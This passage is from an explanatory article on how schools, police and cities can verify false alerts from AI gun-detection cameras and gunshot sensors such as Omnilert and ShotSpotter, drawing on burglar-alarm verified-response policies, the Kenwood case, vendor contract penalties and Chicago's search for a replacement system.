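| A reviewer has cancelled the alert | Police stay away unless there is new evidence | A wrongly cancelled gun goes unanswered until someone sees it |
| A local reviewer thinks it may be a gun | Students stay in their rooms, and police set off while staff or a drone take another look | Little delay if the check ends before police arrive |
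| Someone has seen a gun directly or heard shots | Armed police go in at once | No added delay |

Police can start driving while reviewers check the alert. At Kenwood, officers took up to six minutes to arrive, and the reviewers needed no more than two. If officers had set off when the alert arrived, they would have been about four minutes away when the reviewers cancelled it. But if Baltimore County sent a car for every alert, it would send about three a day, based on the low estimate of 2,000 alerts in two years. Nearly all would turn back, and each trip would keep officers from other callers. It makes more sense to send a car during the check only when a local reviewer is in doubt.

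Calling staff at the scene can provide information that isn't in the picture. A band teacher in Oviedo could have identified the object as a clarinet in a few seconds. But a teacher who goes to look may walk towards a gunman, so staff should report only what they can already see from a safe place.

Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. They describe one case in which a caller reported a man waving a gun outside a taco shop, and the drone's camera showed him lighting a cigarette with it. The officers knew before they arrived that it was probably a lighter. By the department's own count, which covers many kinds of calls, the drone's view made a patrol car unnecessary in roughly a fifth of flights.

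A drone would have been useful at Kenwood only if it had arrived before the police. Even then, its video might have shown just four boys outside a school, because Taki Allen had put the bag in his pocket. Drones also can't show what is happening inside a cafeteria, and they film other people on the way. They are probably best suited to alerts about gunfire outdoors, where an officer can check the video for a victim or someone lighting fireworks before driving up to a child.

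Officers can also reduce the harm of a false alert by parking at a distance and watching first. If that made a false response a tenth as harmful, a delay would be 2,000 times as bad as a false response instead of 200 times. That is almost enough to justify sending an officer even after the alert is cancelled. A principal who is still worried could therefore reasonably ask for one officer to stop by and talk to her, as long as the officer knows about the cancellation.

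### Burglar alarms and verified response

Police have dealt with mostly false alerts for decades because of burglar alarms. Rana Sampson's guide for US police, *False Burglar Alarms*, estimates that 94% to 98% of alarm calls are false. The causes are mostly mundane, such as an employee entering the wrong code or a door that doesn't close properly.

Some cities adopted a policy called verified response, under which police answer an alarm only after independent evidence supports it. Before Salt Lake City adopted it in December 2000, more than 99% of the alarms its officers answered were false. Afterward, owners had to arrange for a private guard or someone else to check first, and police dispatches to burglar alarms fell by about 90%, from more than 8,000 a year to fewer than 1,000.

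Seattle made a similar change in October 2024. Its police had received about 13,000 alarm calls in 2023, and fewer than 4% involved a crime that led to an arrest or a report. The police now respond only if there is supporting evidence, such as video, audio or a witness, or if someone has pressed a panic alarm. Dallas introduced verified response for businesses in 2006 but dropped it the next year after business owners objected.

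Call verification is less strict. The company monitoring the alarm phones the owner and, if nobody answers, a second number before it contacts police. The alarm industry prefers this because police still come when nobody picks up. The two calls take a minute or two, and they work well for burglar alarms because the person who set off a false alarm can often answer the phone.

In 2023 The Monitoring Association, an industry group, published a scoring standard called AVS-01. It lets a monitoring company pass its evidence to dispatchers as a number:

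| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No request for police |
| 1 | A request with little or no further information |
| 2 | A person is there, or very probably is, but their intent is unknown |
| 3 | There is a confirmed threat to property |
| 4 | There is a confirmed threat to life |

A dispatcher can use the level to set a call's priority, which partly solves the problem of notes that don't affect the police response. But AVS-01 would be hard to apply to a gun-detecting camera, because the camera plainly shows a person and the doubt is about what they are holding. A reviewer who mistakes a snack bag for a gun would probably choose level 4, and the officers would hear that the threat was confirmed. A scale for gun alerts should instead record whether the evidence comes from software alone, a reviewed picture, or a witness who has seen the object directly.

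The comparison with burglar alarms has other limits. A late response to a burglary usually puts only property at risk, but people can die if police are slow to reach a gunman. For this reason, cities with verified response generally exempt panic and robbery alarms. A shop owner can hire a guard to look at a broken window, but few guards would agree to check on a gunman. Cities can also fine the owner of a faulty burglar alarm, whereas a student flagged by a camera has no control over the camera.

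A 911 call is the obvious independent evidence that a gunshot alert is correct. Police data reported by South Side Weekly show that Chicago officers were far more likely to help a victim, recover a gun or make an arrest when an alert was accompanied by a call. But according to a statement in favour of ShotSpotter, published by Chicago's Community Commission for Public Safety and Accountability, over 75% of police responses to alerts had no accompanying call. Requiring one would prevent most of the false trips but leave some shooting victims unattended. Peter Chico, an alderman and former police officer, asked "What about when there are no calls?" in WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026).

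The detector may also leave police with less independent evidence. ShotSpotter caused an estimated 42.1% drop in Detroit's average weekly 911 calls about gunshots, according to a University of Michigan fact sheet (2026). If people stop calling because they assume the sensors have detected the shot, the absence of a call is weaker evidence that no shot was fired, and police lose witnesses who might have described the shooter.

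When no one has called the police about an alert, a sensible compromise is to send a car anyway, but at a lower priority and with different instructions. Officers would look for victims and casings, and they would stop someone only if they had other grounds for suspecting that person.

### What Baltimore County changed

Baltimore County first responded to Kenwood mainly with training. In October 2025, Baltimore County Public Schools promised to add reminders about Omnilert to its annual safety exercises. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, had asked for a review and agreed with both agencies on annual retraining. "When something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points," Jones said, according to The Baltimore Banner.

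In November, the inspector general recommended the app, a review of how many people receive alerts, and training for the district's executives and the police twice a year, The Banner reported. The district accepted the recommendations. It had already retrained all its administrators and police partners that month and reminded school resource officers what to do after hours.

Training matters, since the district couldn't produce attendance records for its earlier sessions. But a principal might go years without receiving an alert that frightens her, and by then she may have forgotten whom to call. The app and a shorter list would still help people who have forgotten their training. Neither would help a dispatcher who receives a phone call about an old alert, and the district's announced changes do not include a link to the police dispatch system.

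Besides damages, the students are asking a court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detection or similar systems until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The district already has some procedures of each kind, so a judge would have to decide what "adequate" means. A drill would help more than another written policy. An official could issue a practice alert, cancel it, have someone report the alert to the police by phone, and see whether the dispatcher finds out it was cancelled.

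The Lawyers' Committee goes further in some of its recommendations for schools and police. It recommends training officers to look for grounds to suspect each person they stop, and to intervene when a colleague violates someone's rights. It also recommends requiring school officials to confirm that a picture shows a firearm before using an alert to summon police.

That last requirement is too strict if taken literally. Reviewers often cannot confirm a gun from a small, dark picture, and in the invented example even an alert that a good reviewer passes has only a 15% chance of being real. If officials had to be more than 50% sure, police would not respond to any of those alerts without further evidence. That threshold would make sense only if a delayed response to a real gun were no worse than a false armed response. Officials could use the stricter standard for telling officers that a student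 has a gun, and a lower one for asking them to come closer.

The lawsuit could also make false alerts more expensive for the vendor. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, writes that the case puts the companies' promises of safer schools under scrutiny. Omnilert faces a separate suit in Nashville over the gun its software didn't detect. A company that may have to pay for both false alerts and missed guns has more reason to balance the two than one that expects blame only for missed guns.

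### What contracts should measure

Baltimore County's three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert ends in 2027, which gives the district a chance to ask for better records. The most useful record would be a log of every flag, with the picture, the time, each reviewer's decision and what the object turned out to be. The log should also include every police response and everyone officers stopped, searched or handcuffed. Unless it includes the flags that reviewers dismiss, nobody can check whether reviewers are dismissing real guns.

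Schools can't rely on vendors to publish false-alert rates. Fortune (2025) reports that companies keep these rates to themselves and that the public can't learn them unless schools track the data. Its example is Gaggle, software that monitors students' online accounts. Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. The public learned this only because the district had kept records and released them after a public records request.

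Cities also need to log missed shootings. Type Investigations (2024) found that in 2023, more than 100 fatal and nearly 400 nonfatal shootings in ShotSpotter's Chicago coverage area had no alert. The log should record which missed shootings happened indoors, so that the city can separate the system's errors from shootings it could not have detected.

Publishing precision alone would encourage a vendor to send only the clearest alerts. Penalizing only missed shootings, as New York's contract does, encourages the vendor to send doubtful alerts too. SoundThinking says that contract's 90% standard is stricter than any other customer's, but raising it would still not penalize false alerts.

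A contract could penalize the vendor for both missed shootings and false alerts. Suppose the vendor loses $2,000 for each missed shooting and $100 for each false alert. To minimize its penalties, the vendor should have its reviewers publish any sound with more than about a 5% chance of being gunfire. At that threshold, the expected penalty for publishing the sound equals the expected penalty for dismissing it. A city that wants to send police to fewer false alerts can raise the penalty for them.

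In practice, police can prove only some of the errors. If they identify half of the missed shootings but only one in ten false alerts, the $100 penalty averages $10 per false alert, and the vendor can profitably publish alerts for sounds with a 1% chance of being gunfire. The city could base the penalties on secret tests with known shots and noises instead of treating every unconfirmed alert as false.

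### Chicago's search for a new system

Chicago has a chance to write such a contract. The city issued its *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Gun Violence Detection Technology* on February 3, 2025, with bids due by April 11. WTTW News reports that a new system must cover the whole city and report incidents and their locations within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. It is unclear whether any existing system can do this.

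Those figures also don't make clear what the 95% measures. If 95% of alerts must be real shootings, police will struggle to check whether the system meets the target, because they find evidence after only a fraction of real shootings. If the system must detect 95% of shootings, a vendor could meet the target by reporting every loud bang. The 60-second limit makes over-reporting more tempting, because reviewers short of time would have to choose between sending a late alert and sending a doubtful one.

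Nine firms, including SoundThinking, submitted bids. On October 20, 2026, the city's chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced a trial in six police districts on the South and West sides, to begin by November 3. Roberts wrote that the trial would "independently evaluate vendors' claims", in a letter quoted in WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System in 6 South, West Side* (2026).

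The plan lasted three weeks. After aldermen objected, Roberts said on November 10 that the city had halted it and would test products from several firms instead of one, according to WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026). The trial could also include a gun-detecting camera system already in use at Navy Pier, according to CBS News' *Chicago public safety technology pilot program could include AI-powered gun detection system*.

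Testing several products is an improvement, because the city can compare how they respond to the same sounds. But the council's 30-day deadline runs out in December, and a trial that ends by then can't show how the sensors handle fireworks in early July. Roberts could fairly use this to explain a delay.

The trial could also help with the dispute about response times. Brian Hopkins, who chairs the council's Public Safety Committee, complained in Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) that the analysis crediting ShotSpotter's removal with faster responses had established "no causation". If the city chose at random which districts received sensors first, it could compare them with the districts still waiting. It would need reliable arrival times, but in July 2026 the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up*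 (2026) found that police had fully carried out only one of the office's 2023 recommendations on recording them.

The same follow-up mentions plans for a new dispatch system and for phones that would give every officer access to it. Chicago could design that system from the start to include each alert's source, review status and any cancellation, which is usually easier than adding them later.

Residents seem to want the detector despite its errors. On November 3, nearly 72% of voters supported a replacement. In a September poll of 1,108 adults for WTTW News, 69% thought a gunshot detection system would probably speed up police responses to gun violence, but 59% expected it to send police to places where nobody had fired a gun, and 52% thought it would probably lead to more unjustified arrests. Black and Latino residents were more supportive than white residents and less worried about such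 effects. This is a good reason not to dismiss the technology on their behalf, although respondents weren't asked to choose between different rules for police.

### How much time a check costs

The main objection to these checks is that people may die while someone reviews an image. Shootings are often short. J. Pete Blair and Katherine Schweit studied 160 active-shooter attacks in the United States from 2000 to 2013 for the FBI, and were able to establish how long 63 of them lasted. Of these, 44 ended within five minutes, including 23 that ended within two.

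With a two-minute check and a six-minute drive, police would arrive after eight minutes. Without the check, they would arrive after six, still too late to stop most of those 44 attacks if the alert came with the first shot. The two minutes matter most in the 19 longer attacks and for the wounded. They could also matter if a camera detects the gun several minutes before the attack begins, which is when the technology is most valuable.

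Checking an alert can cause a harmful delay, but schools can avoid most of it. Police can drive to the school while staff check a doubtful picture, and a principal can lock the doors without waiting for the police or the check. Once someone hears shots or sees a gun in person, police don't need to wait for a review. The check then delays only responses that depend entirely on the software.

SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Chicago* argues that a gunshot victim's chance of survival can drop dramatically within three to five minutes without help. That is a strong argument for speed, but New York's gunshot-sensor alerts reached the police in 43 seconds on average, including the time for the company's own review. In Chicago, even with this review, officers arrived more than two minutes faster on average for alerts than for 911 calls.

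If minutes decide whether victims survive, the city should also consider who goes to the scene. WTTW News reports that Chicago never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics. Sending an ambulance to every alert would be expensive, and the crew might have to wait nearby until police said it was safe. But the city could send one as soon as a 911 caller or an officer at the scene reported that someone seemed to have been hit, which would save time without requiring anyone to point a gun.
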